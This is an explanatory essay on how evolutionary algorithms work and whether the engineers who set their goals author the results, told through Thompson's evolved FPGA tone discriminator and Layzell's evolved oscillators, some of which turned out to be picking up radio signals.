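# Surprising designs from evolutionary algorithms, and whether the engineers who set the goal are their authors

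## How an evolutionary algorithm works, and what calling someone an author can mean

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that repeatedly varies candidate designs, scores them and builds the next round from the better ones. The idea goes back to the 1950s, and in the 1960s several people independently turned it into working methods. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg used it to tune devices such as airfoils. In the United States, Lawrence Fogel evolved small abstract machines, and John Holland, at the University of Michigan, invented the genetic algorithm, which encodes designs as strings. Eiben and Schoenauer, in *Evolutionary Computing*, treat these methods as variants of one technology, along with the later genetic programming, in which the candidates are computer programs.

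Evolutionary algorithms often produce designs unlike anything their users had in mind. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects accounts from the work of more than fifty researchers whose own experiments surprised them. Usually a person had written the rule that scored the candidates, and the program returned a design they had not drawn and sometimes could not explain. Whether that person is the design's author depends partly on what the program does and partly on what "author" means.

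### The loop

A program can vary a design only after the design has been encoded, often as a string of bits. This encoding is called the design's genotype. In *Genetic Algorithms*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (1995) gives the example of a robot that must find its way from an entrance to an exit. Two bits encode each move (00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward, 11 for right), so a string of 200 bits describes a route of 100 moves.

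The program starts with a population of random strings. It then scores each string using a rule called the fitness function, and uses the scores to choose which strings to keep. In the robot example, the program uses each string to control the robot and measures how far from the exit the robot ends up. Shorter distances get higher scores.

The program then selects parents from the population, giving better candidates a higher chance of being chosen. In roulette-wheel selection, each candidate's chance is proportional to its score. Tournament selection, which Eiben and Schoenauer describe as more widely used, takes a few candidates at random and picks the best of them. Weak candidates usually keep some chance of becoming parents under either method, which helps preserve variety.

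Two operations turn parents into offspring. Crossover cuts two parent strings at the same random place and swaps the tails. Mutation flips each bit with a small probability, typically around one in a thousand. The offspring replace some or all of the old population, and the program returns to the scoring step. Each pass is a generation. Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (1996) gives 50 to 500 or more generations as the usual length of a run. The run stops when its computing time runs out, the best score has not improved for a while, or a candidate meets a target.

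### One generation, by hand

The simplest standard example scores a string by counting its ones. Theorists call this fitness function OneMax. *When Switching Algorithms Helps* (2026) defines it as the sum of the bits, OneMax(x) = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Mitchell's textbook sets a 20-bit version as an exercise, with a population of 100, a crossover probability of 0.7 and a mutation probability of 0.001 per bit. With the same probabilities, a population of four is small enough to follow on paper. Suppose the random start is this:

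| String | Bits | Ones | Slice of the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 01101 00110 10001 01110 | 10 | 25% |
| B | 11011 11010 01101 10010 | 12 | 30% |
| C | 00100 01101 00011 00100 | 7 | 17.5% |
| D | 01001 10010 11011 01101 | 11 | 27.5% |

The four strings hold 40 ones, an average of 10. Suppose the program spins the wheel four times and draws B and D as one pair of parents and B and A as the other. C leaves no offspring, which is as much bad luck as bad quality, because a string with a 17.5% slice misses all four spins about 46% of the time.

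B and D cross over after the tenth bit. B's first half joined to D's second half gives a string with 14 ones, more than either parent had, and the leftover halves give a string with 9. B and A happen not to cross over, so the program copies them unchanged. The program then mutates the strings, giving each bit a one in a thousand chance of flipping. The chance that any of the 80 bits flips is only about 8%, but suppose the third bit of the string with 14 ones changes from 0 to 1.

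| String | Bits | Ones | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 11111 11010 11011 01101 | 15 | B and D crossed, one bit flipped |
| F | 01001 10010 01101 10010 | 9 | B and D crossed |
| B | 11011 11010 01101 10010 | 12 | copy |
| A | 01101 00110 10001 01110 | 10 | copy |

The total is now 46 and the average 11.5. Selection added five of the six extra 1s by choosing B twice and leaving out C, and mutation added the other. Crossover only moved existing 1s between strings, but this produced a string better than any in the starting population. Progress is not guaranteed at every step. In the 8-bit example in Mitchell's textbook, the average rises from 3 to 3.5, but the best string disappears.

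Repeated enough times, the procedure reaches twenty ones much sooner than guessing among the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit strings would. A simplified version flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change if it helps. When k zeros remain, a flip hits one of them with probability k/20, so the next improvement takes 20/k attempts on average. Starting from ten zeros, the expected total is 20 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/1), or about 59 attempts. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) gives the general result that standard evolutionary algorithms need an expected time of order n log n on a string of n bits.

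In another version of OneMax, the score is the number of positions that match a secret target string. Methods that treat all positions and both bit values alike run on it exactly as they do on the ordinary version, so the variation step doesn't have to change when the goal does. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, makes the general point that the loop can work without any information about what a genotype means, because only the fitness function interprets it.

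### What a person decides

In *A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, Koza and Poli list five things the user must specify before a run of genetic programming. Dividing these a little more finely and applying them to evolutionary algorithms in general gives seven decisions.

1. The encoding, which fixes what a genotype can describe. No 200-bit string in the robot example describes a route of 101 moves.
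2. The building blocks. For an electrical circuit these may be transistors, capacitors and resistors; for a robot that mops floors, moving, turning and swishing the mop.
3. The test conditions: the inputs, starting positions or surroundings in which each candidate has to perform. John Koza, who developed genetic programming, once evolved a program for stacking blocks in order and tested each candidate on 166 starting arrangements, chosen to cover the different kinds that could occur.
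4. The fitness function.
5. The variation settings, such as the size of the population and the rates of crossover and mutation.
6. When to stop.
7. Which result to keep. The usual choice is the best candidate that appeared at any time in the run, but people who want a design and not a statistic can run the program many times and keep one good outcome.

After that, Koza and Poli note, there is usually no human intervention until the end, except perhaps a judgement about when to end it. (Interactive evolution, in which a person chooses the parents of each generation by eye, is different.)

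The same seven headings can cover very different amounts of work. Toffoli imagines an engineer who wants to evolve a camera. A fitness function that only checks whether the object takes photographs is nearly useless, because every half-built camera scores zero and selection can't favour the better ones. So the engineer has to reward the intermediate steps towards a lens, a shutter, a light-tight case and a film transport, in a sensible order. That puts a lot of knowledge about cameras into the scoring rule. Toffoli thinks this defeats the purpose, because writing the fitness function was supposed to take much less knowledge than designing the object. OneMax is an extreme case, since anyone who can read the rule can write down the winning string.

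An engineer can also make a decision without knowing what it will lead to. Eiben and Schoenauer report that the effect of even a single setting is often unpredictable, and that most researchers find good values by testing combinations of settings, with dozens of runs for each.

### Why the programmer can be surprised

Lehman and colleagues define surprise as observing an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected based on intuition, past experience or theory. It may seem odd that a program could surprise its own programmer, since an algorithm is a list of unambiguous instructions and whoever wrote the list could presumably work out the result.

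Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. This can be hard to determine even for tiny programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and one with five states and two symbols has a rule table of just ten entries. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found such a machine that starts on a blank tape and halts after 47,176,870 steps. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that no halting machine of that size runs longer. They had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and thirteen of these needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps.

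Nobody knows whether a six-state machine called Antihydra ever halts, although its behaviour can be described in a few lines of arithmetic. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) give the rules in *At the Limits of Computability*. The machine updates a pair of numbers that starts at (0, 4). If the second number, n, is even, the first number increases by 2 and n becomes 3n/2 + 2. If n is odd, the first number decreases by 1 and n becomes (3n + 3)/2. The machine halts if n is ever odd while the first number is 0. The first five pairs are (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23) and (5, 36).

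Lehman and colleagues appeal to results of this sort, but the theorem has limited relevance here. It rules out a single method that works for all programs, but doesn't show how hard any particular program is to predict. An evolutionary run also has a stopping rule, so whether it halts is seldom in doubt. The more relevant obstacle is computational irreducibility, which Zwirn (2023) discusses in *Explaining Emergence*. A process is irreducible if the only way to learn its state at step n is to work through the earlier steps, or something close to them. One of Zwirn's examples is Langton's ant, a point that moves about a grid, turning left on white squares and right on black ones and changing each square's colour as it leaves. For about 10,000 steps its path looks random. Then it starts building a straight road by repeating a 104-step pattern, and it has kept doing so for as long as anyone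 has watched. No one has proved from the rules that this must happen, and Zwirn grants that no one has rigorously proved the ant irreducible either. So the claim that a particular program's outcome cannot be known without running it often means only that nobody has found another way.

Some outcomes are easy to predict even when the details are not. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) uses this point to object to talk of irreducibility, noting that the motion of air molecules in a room is hopelessly complicated, yet pressure, volume and temperature follow a one-line law. The 20-bit run is similar. Different random numbers give a different history, and it is hard to predict in which generation the string of all ones will appear, but we can expect it to appear.

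So the kind of surprise that matters here requires high-scoring candidates that the person has not thought of, not just a long computation. Counting ones leaves no room for such candidates, while the goal "end as near the exit as possible" may allow thousands of routes. There is even more room for surprise when the test runs in a simulator that somebody else wrote, or on real hardware, as with the circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in 1996, because the score then depends on things outside the programmer's code.

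After hearing the explanation for a surprising result, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about this hindsight bias and ask them to give the original experimenters some leeway.

### Five senses of "author", and three levels of a design

When people call someone the author of a thing, they may mean that the person *caused* it, in the sense that the thing would not exist if the person had not acted. This is a weak requirement, since someone who knocks a glass off a table has caused the exact pattern of splinters on the floor.

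Calling someone an author may mean that the person *controlled* the work's features, in that they could have changed a feature by acting differently, and knew how. A potter controls the width of a bowl in this way. Someone who throws a bucket of paint at a wall controls the colour but has very little control over the outline.

To *intend* a result is to aim at it beforehand. Intention does not require control, since a gambler who bets on 17 and wins aimed at that result without controlling it. Intention can also matter a great deal when the outcome is the same. Toffoli notes that criminal law distinguishes murder from accidental manslaughter. Some philosophical theories of artifacts give a maker's intention similar weight.

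*Understanding* a result means being able to explain how it works or why it has the features it has. A baker may follow a family recipe for years without knowing why the dough needs salt, and a mechanic may fully understand an engine she had no part in making. People can also lack this understanding of the problem being solved. The heading of Holland's article *Genetic Algorithms* refers to programs that solve complex problems "even their creators do not fully understand".

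Finally, a person can *adopt* a result as their own after it exists. For example, a minister reads a speech an aide wrote, decides to give it, and from then on takes the praise and blame for it.

Any of the five can hold for one aspect of a design and fail for another, so it helps to separate three levels: the task (what the design is for), the behaviour (what it does when tested) and the mechanism (how it does it). A thermostat's task is to keep a room comfortable. Its behaviour is to switch the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Its mechanism may be a metal strip that bends as it warms, or a sensor and a chip. Most people who buy one intend the task, control the behaviour by turning a dial, and have never thought about the mechanism.

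A fitness function normally scores only how a candidate behaves under test conditions that somebody chose. That person hopes the score reflects how well the candidate does the intended task, but typically leaves the mechanism open. This leaves room for what researchers call an exploit, a candidate that scores well in a way its users did not want. Suppose someone evolves heating controllers and scores them by the reading on a wall thermometer. A controller that switches on a small lamp beside the thermometer could get a perfect score while the room stays freezing.

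## Thompson's tone discriminator: a circuit that used the analog physics of a digital chip

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex in England, used a genetic algorithm to produce a circuit that distinguishes two tones. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit the user can change at any time by loading new bits into its memory. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the experiment as the first to evolve an FPGA configuration directly, by loading each candidate into a real chip and measuring its performance. Researchers call this intrinsic evolution, as opposed to extrinsic evolution, in which the candidates run in a simulator and only the winner goes onto a chip.

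Engineers use an FPGA as a digital chip, but its transistors can pass a smooth range of voltages. Digital designers arrange their circuits so that each transistor is fully on or fully off nearly all the time, and they ignore the values in between. Thompson's algorithm was not restricted in this way. It produced a circuit whose workings he and a colleague could only partly explain.

### The chip and the task

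The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, which was not yet on sale. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of its 64 by 64 grid of cells. Each cell computes a simple logical function of two or three inputs. It can send the result to any of its four neighbours, or pass one neighbour's signal straight through to another. Eighteen bits configure one cell, so a genotype of 1,800 bits describes the whole corner. Thompson fixed one input point and one output point in advance. The connections inside this chip run only one way, so no string of bits could damage it, and the program could try any string without checking it first.

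The input was a square wave, a voltage that alternates between low and high, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz (a thousand or ten thousand cycles a second). The output was supposed to be 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other.

A clock would have made the task easy. *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997), an article in *New Scientist*, explains that a human designer would count clock ticks between one peak of the wave and the next, and find ten times as many for the slower tone. A resistor and a capacitor outside the chip would also have worked, but Thompson allowed neither option. The circuit had to tell the tones apart with a hundred cells that each react to their input within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while one cycle of the tones lasts 100,000 or 1,000,000 nanoseconds. Thompson writes that "many people thought this would not be possible."

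The genetic algorithm was close to standard. It began with 50 random strings. In each generation, the program copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. On average, the top string produced twice as many offspring as the middle one. The crossover probability was 0.7, and each new string had an average of 2.7 mutations. To test a string, a desktop computer loaded it into the chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in a newly shuffled order.

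### The scoring rule

A small circuit called an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. Let iₜ be its reading at the end of burst t, S₁ the set of five bursts at 1 kHz and S₁₀ the set of five at 10 kHz. Thompson's fitness function is then

fitness ∝ | k₁ Σ iₜ (over t in S₁) − k₂ Σ iₜ (over t in S₁₀) |

where k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. (The sign ∝ leaves out a constant factor in front, which makes no difference when selection goes by rank.) In words, a candidate scores well if its average output during one tone is far from its average output during the other. The vertical bars mean that either tone may be the high one.

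The experiment depended on the two constants. A circuit that just connects its input to its output is high half the time whichever tone is playing, so its two averages should be equal and its score should be zero. In practice, the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two tones, about 0.7% apart judging by the ratio of the constants. With both constants set to 1, this difference gave the copying circuits a nonzero score, and evolution got stuck on them because small changes did not lead to anything better. Thompson therefore adjusted the constants by experiment until the copying circuits scored zero.

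An earlier scoring rule had failed completely because it measured only whether the output was above or below the voltage at which the chip counts a signal as a logical 1. This hid most small improvements. A circuit whose output shifted by a tenth of a volt in the right direction would usually score the same as one whose output did not shift. Thompson remarks that working out how to score a behaviour can be a substantial task.

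Like the engineer in Toffoli's camera example, Thompson had to put knowledge into his fitness function. He used what he knew about his measuring equipment and about how runs get stuck, but nothing in the equation concerns how a circuit might measure time.

### From generation 0 to generation 5,000

Thompson kept an oscilloscope, a screen that draws voltage against time, attached to the output pin. The best candidate changed as follows.

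| Generation | Output during the 1 kHz tone | Output during the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | steady 5 V | steady 5 V |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | high, with occasional drops | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | almost perfectly steady 5 V | still not steady |
| 1,400 | mostly high, with strange waveforms | mostly low, with strange waveforms |
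| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | 0 V, apart from rare spikes in the output | 5 V, apart from rare spikes in the output |
| 4,100 | steady 0 V | steady 5 V |

The first winner produced 5 volts whatever it received, and scored slightly above zero only because of measurement noise. The generation 220 circuit, which copied its input, added a ripple to the high part of the wave. The ripple was faster than the chip could switch between logical 0 and 1, so the output wobbled at a voltage just below the normal high level, which a digital designer would regard as a fault.

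Evolution changed course during the run instead of steadily refining one idea. By generation 1,100 the output for the slow tone was nearly perfect, but by generation 1,400 that behaviour had gone. Between then and generation 2,800 the outputs for the two tones swapped, so that the slow tone now gave the low output. The fitness function used an absolute value, so the swap carried no penalty. Thompson thinks it is generally wise to allow several solutions, because this makes it easier to find one. He says the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer.

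Thompson let the run continue for about a thousand generations after the last visible improvement and took the best candidate of generation 5,000 as the final circuit, a choice he calls arbitrary. The experiment lasted two to three weeks. Almost all of that time was spent playing tones, since testing 50 candidates for five seconds each over 5,000 generations takes about two weeks. He was busy with another project meanwhile and reports that the run took up no human time.

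### Thirty-two cells, some of them connected to nothing

Thompson then tried to find out which of the hundred cells mattered. He first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output and set aside the cells that lay on none of them, which left about half. Next he had a program clamp cells at random, holding each one's output at a constant 0 or 1, and keep each clamp that did not lower the score. Some cells in the top-left corner had effects too slight for the program to detect one at a time, though the loss was obvious once it had clamped them all. Thompson checked these cells himself, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after each clamp for stray spikes.

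Thompson ended with 32 cells that the circuit needed. A few of these, shaded grey in his diagram, had no route to the output. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner did only slight harm, adding unwanted pulses or a short delay before the output changed. Clamping the grey cell at the bottom right severely damaged performance, even though the output of its function unit was not connected to anything. Two working connections did pass through that cell, however. Thompson suggested that the grey cells affected their immediate neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one wire disturbs another wire nearby.

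### Heat, and a move across the chip

The circuit could measure time only against the natural speed of its own components, which varies with temperature. While the population was evolving, the chip's case was at 31°C, give or take five degrees. Thompson found that at that temperature the final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies the output flickered, but both test tones were well outside that range.

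Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. The range of frequencies where the output was uncertain shifted up or down. For a small fraction of the time, the output for the fast tone dropped to 0 volts at 43°C, and the output for the slow tone jumped to 5 volts at 23.5°C. The circuit worked perfectly within the ten-degree range in which the population had evolved, and Thompson thought it unreasonable to expect more.

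To find out whether the circuit also depended on small peculiarities of the silicon where it had evolved, he loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The candidate that had been best lost about 7% of its score, but another came within 0.1% of perfect, and after 100 more generations performance was perfect again. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original region, the candidate that had been best in the new region did worse and another performed perfectly. The circuit did depend on its location, but the population was varied enough to compensate for most of the change.

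### How the circuit measures time

Thompson and his Sussex colleague Paul Layzell later investigated how the circuit worked. They first treated every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate, which let them draw a conventional logic diagram and divide it into three parts, A, B and C. Parts A and B contain feedback loops, in which a cell's output affects its own input. Part C is built around another loop, which keeps the final output steady.

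In many of the gates in the diagram, one input can make the other irrelevant. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever the other input is. Whenever the incoming wave goes high, a cascade of such gates breaks every loop in A and B, and both parts settle to fixed values within 20 nanoseconds. They stay fixed until the wave goes low again, which takes 50,000 nanoseconds for the fast tone and 500,000 for the slow one. So the circuit should be inactive for almost all of each high pulse.

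The output nevertheless depends on how long the pulse lasted. Thompson and Layzell sent in single pulses, which had never been part of the test, and within 200 nanoseconds of the end of each pulse the output settled at the correct value for its length. Something in the chip must therefore have kept changing while no gate was switching.

They found this hard to believe and looked for hidden activity. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin one at a time. This sometimes spoiled the circuit's behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still working, and saw no activity. To check whether blips too brief to show up at the pin were going round the loops, they designed a small trap out of two spare cells, which caught none.

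Attempts to reproduce the circuit outside the FPGA failed. A computer simulation never discriminated between the tones, even with a wide range of delays and stray capacitances. Neither did a version built from separate chips to imitate the way the FPGA implements its gates. Both did go quiet soon after a pulse began, as the real circuit did.

Thompson and Layzell found their most useful clue by going back through the evolutionary run to the first circuit that had responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate ancestor always oscillated at the slower rate, although the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. They differed only in details that should not affect a digital circuit, such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

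Part A of the final circuit behaves similarly. When the pulse ends, A starts to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation depend on the pulse's length. Parts B and C turn that difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this second step well and could simulate it. It depends on exact delays in the wires from A to B and C, and all the grey cells are on or next to those wires. Interfering with a grey cell has much the same effect as changing one of the delays.

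They never identified what makes A start differently after a long pulse. They ruled out several candidates, including circulating blips and the chip heating itself. They guessed that an unknown stray capacitance (an unintended capacity in the chip's structure to store a little charge) slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but said they could not be sure.

Without knowing what the timing effect was, Thompson and Layzell could say that the circuit was very unlikely to run well for a month and then misbehave, because every high pulse forces the logic back to the same fixed state. Their incomplete analysis was therefore of practical use to an engineer who might worry about long-term failure in such a strange circuit.

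### Leaving out the design rules on purpose

Thompson had deliberately removed the usual restrictions to see what would happen without them, so the circuit's use of physics did not take him by surprise. In *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, a magazine article about his laboratory, he told Taubes, "I allow evolution to write all the design rules."

To design the circuit on paper without simplifying, Thompson says, a person would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it, and would have to consider them all at every stage. Because nobody can do this, designers break the system into parts that they can understand separately, limit how the parts may affect each other, and repeat the process at higher levels. One of these limits is a clock, which allows feedback to take effect only at fixed moments so that the transistors have time to settle in between.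 An evolutionary algorithm that tests real hardware can measure what a circuit does instead of having to predict it. Thompson concluded that the algorithm did not need the designers' limits, and left them out.

If the encoding can describe only conventional circuits, the search is smaller, the result is likely to behave well, and an engineer can analyse it by established methods. Davidson describes how Julian Miller and Peter Thomson at Napier University in Edinburgh took this approach, evolving lists of logic gates and the connections between them. They obtained arithmetic units, including a multiplier that Thomson said used far fewer resources than a human design would. So even constrained evolution can produce an unexpected arrangement of gates, although each gate works as a standard logic gate.

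One reason to drop the limits is that better circuits may lie outside them. Another is that a conventional architecture, which suits a person working from the top down, may be hard to improve by small random changes. Thompson's result supports the first reason, but some of the numbers make that support look stronger than it is. He told Taubes that a human designer would have needed 10 to 100 times as many logic elements, or else a clock. That estimate assumes the designer follows Thompson's unusual ban on clocks, and in his paper Thompson concedes that a claim of this sort is "always open to attack from genius designers".

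Leaving out the clock freed the circuit from a fixed rhythm but also removed the obvious way to do the job. A ring of cells that keeps passing a signal around can act as a clock, but Davidson reports that Thompson thought one unlikely to evolve because it would need far more than 100 cells. Thompson had therefore blocked the solutions he could think of. He had good reason to expect that any successful circuit would use the silicon in an unconventional way, but he did not know which way, and the later analysis shows that he was far from being able to work it out.

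### What the retellings changed

Some details of the experiment changed in popular retellings. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), a widely available version, says that the chip used 37 cells, that five of them were disconnected from the rest, and that disabling any one of the five destroyed the chip's ability to tell the tones apart. The figure of 37 probably comes from Davidson, who wrote that 32 cells were essential and that "a further five" had no logical connection to the output. Thompson's paper gives 32 for the whole working circuit. Taubes gives the same count, including the unconnected cells, with the other 68 cells clamped. The unconnected cells were also not equally vital, since clamping some of them did only slight damage.

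Damn Interesting also attributes the influence of these cells to "magnetic flux". Thompson raised electromagnetic coupling as one possibility in 1996 but did not establish it. According to the later analysis, the grey cells adjust some sensitive delays, which makes them less mysterious than the retellings suggest. The greater puzzle is in part A, among cells with ordinary connections.

Thompson scored circuits by the difference between their average output voltages for the two tones, not by how often they identified a tone correctly. The same article is therefore wrong to report that by generation 1,400 the chip was identifying tones correctly more than half the time. A candidate at that stage gave an untidy output that was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other.

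On temperature, Taubes writes that a change of a few degrees stopped Thompson's circuits from working, and that they would not work on another chip of the same type. The tone discriminator was sturdier than that. It tolerated a ten-degree range without error and then deteriorated gradually. Thompson and Layzell did try it on a second chip, and describe its performance there as degraded. Taubes may have had other circuits in mind as well. He mentions some that had come to depend on the activity of the computer running the genetic algorithm, one of which failed during a public demonstration after Thompson made a small change to the program. (Layzell and Jon Bird later met a more striking case of outside influence when they tried to evolve an oscillator, which the anecdote collection *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells.)

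In a follow-up to the tone experiment, the chip learned to respond to the spoken words "go" and "stop". Several accounts of the tone experiment add this result, and Davidson opens his article with Thompson demonstrating it.

### Later attempts on other chips

*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports that circuits evolved on FPGAs to oscillate at a chosen frequency were also sensitive to temperature and to the particular piece of silicon.

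Repeating Thompson's experiment became difficult because Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, to which his chip belonged. The chip's makers had published what each configuration bit did, but manufacturers of later FPGAs kept this secret. Hackaday's *Yo Dawg I Heard You Like FPGAs* (2019) describes a group of Cornell students who worked around the problem by programming the old chip's functions into a newer FPGA. This recreates the cells' logic but not their physics, so a circuit evolved on the imitation could exploit only the electrical quirks of the newer chip.

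The other way was to find a modern chip whose configuration format was known. In 2015 two programmers, Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser, presented a full reconstruction of the format for the Lattice iCE40, a cheap low-power FPGA. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used this chip to evolve circuits without a clock on a block of 96 cells. They gave evolution less freedom than Thompson had, because using the full configuration of those cells would have made the search far too large. They allowed connections only between adjacent cells and let each cell take signals from at most two neighbours.

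Whitley and colleagues evolved one circuit to make its output voltage vary as much as possible and another to produce pulses at a chosen frequency. When they loaded the pulse circuit into three other chips of the same model, two gave no output and the third ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and the output recovered when the chip cooled. This circuit was much more fragile than Thompson's, although its task was different and its output was already unsteady before these tests. At that time they were still working on the tone discriminator. The settings of their public software, *BitstreamEvolution*, include fitness functions for pulses and for variation in voltage but none for telling tones apart.

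A year later, a different group succeeded in evolving a tone discriminator. In *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) mapped the structure of the old Xilinx chip onto an iCE40 and evolved the circuit there. The new system could load more than 130 times as many configurations per second as earlier ones. Their success is good evidence that Thompson's result was not a fluke of one chip in one laboratory. It doesn't show whether the new circuit keeps time by the same effect as the old one, because two circuits can pass the same test in different ways.

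More recently, Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Using Evolutionary Computation to Optimize Task Performance of Unclocked, Recurrent Boolean Circuits*, built random networks of logic cells on a current Xilinx chip, again with feedback and no clock, and evolved only the function of each cell. One network of 100 cells evolved to repeat a stream of bits three places late, which requires memory. It had no memory component, and the researchers attribute the memory to capacitance and signal delays in the hardware. Physical effects of the kind Thompson and Layzell suspected can therefore store information in an evolved circuit. But each bit lasted only 0.16 microseconds, so a delay of three places is about half a microsecond. Thompson's circuit has to carry some trace of a pulse that lasts 500 microseconds, and nobody has yet shown what carries it.

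### What Thompson fixed, what he expected and what he did next

Thompson chose the corner of the chip, the encoding, the test tones, the scoring rule and the algorithm's settings before the run. He expected a circuit free of the usual rules to use the silicon more fully than a designer's circuit does, but in his paper he still called it "a surprising feat" to do the job with 32 cells and no outside parts. He told Taubes that the influence of the unconnected cells was "the crazy thing" about the circuit, and the inactivity during the pulse later astonished him and Layzell.

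Thompson never meant the discriminator as a product. After studying it and publishing the results, he turned to its main engineering weakness, that it was tied to one place and one range of temperatures. In his paper, he proposes testing every candidate on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that work on all of them score well. By the time Taubes visited, Thompson had a government grant and was evolving circuits on five chips from different factories, a few of them the equivalent of factory seconds.

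## The evolved radio: circuits that received a signal instead of producing one

Thompson and Layzell had trouble finding what kept time in the tone discriminator, partly because nobody can attach a probe to the inside of an FPGA. By January 1998 Layzell had built a board to make evolved circuits easier to examine. He used it to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regularly repeating signal, and half of his runs succeeded. Some other high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably, and seemed instead to be picking up radio waves from computers in the laboratory and amplifying them.

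### The evolvable motherboard

Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, complains that FPGAs also give researchers no choice of basic component, which is usually digital. His board takes up to six plug-in boards carrying transistors or larger components, and connects them through a triangular grid of wires with about 1,500 electronic switches. In the most direct encoding, each bit of the genotype opens or closes one switch. This allows about 10⁴²⁰ circuits, though most are useless because they connect every wire to every other. A PC can load a new circuit in less than a millisecond.

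A researcher can probe any wire on the board but not the inside of a switch, because the switches are semiconductor devices sealed in packages of 128. A closed switch behaves much like a small resistor, but it also has a little capacitance and inductance. Layzell warned that evolved circuits might rely on such properties, which would make the circuits hard to analyse even though every wire is accessible.

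### An oscillator without capacitors

Engineers usually time an oscillator with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Slower oscillations need larger capacitors or resistors, and large capacitors are difficult to build into a chip. According to *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002), Layzell therefore wanted an oscillator with a precise frequency and no capacitors. He set the target at 25 kHz and allowed the evolving circuits ten transistors. The tone discriminator had shown that evolved circuits could use stray properties of the hardware in place of missing parts.

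A loop of logic gates is likely to oscillate, but a network of transistors oscillates only if its voltages and currents are just right, which almost never happens by chance. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation in preliminary runs, evolution could not get started, the same problem as with Toffoli's half-built cameras. He then rewarded the amplitude of the output even if the output was just noise.

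In the resulting fitness function, a is the amplitude of the output and f is its frequency, both averaged over 20 samples at intervals of 100 microseconds. The lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings are fₘᵢₙ and fₘₐₓ, and T is the target frequency:

fitness = a + k × (fₘᵢₙ / fₘₐₓ) × (T − |T − f|), if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a, if f is 60 Hz or below

The last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly on target. The ratio fₘᵢₙ/fₘₐₓ is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and shrinks as the readings spread out. A converter turned frequency into voltage for the computer to read, and Layzell set it so that 25 kHz gave 3 volts, so k is 3/25,000. A steady signal at 25 kHz therefore adds 3 points to the amplitude score, and a steady signal at 20 kHz adds 2.4. If the readings average 25 kHz but range from 20 to 30 kHz, the ratio is two-thirds and the signal adds 2 points.

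Layzell set the 60 Hz limit to make sure that the converter was detecting oscillation and not hum from British mains electricity, which alternates at 50 Hz. He had thus already thought of one way an outside signal could pass for an oscillation, and had blocked it.

### Ten successful runs, and some radios

Ten of Layzell's 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency, with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target frequencies.

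The two researchers could not say exactly how the successful circuits worked. Thompson had earlier evolved an oscillator in simulation that produced a slow beat by combining two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency, but a typical circuit on Layzell's board did not work this way. Swapping its transistors for others of the same type changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected did not oscillate. They thought the switches, which they couldn't probe, were almost certainly important.

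When Bird and Layzell examined some other high-scoring circuits with an oscilloscope, they saw a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. The signal had passed the test because the test's 20 samples, taken 100 microseconds apart, covered only two milliseconds. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, and that the signals had been stable enough over two milliseconds to score well.

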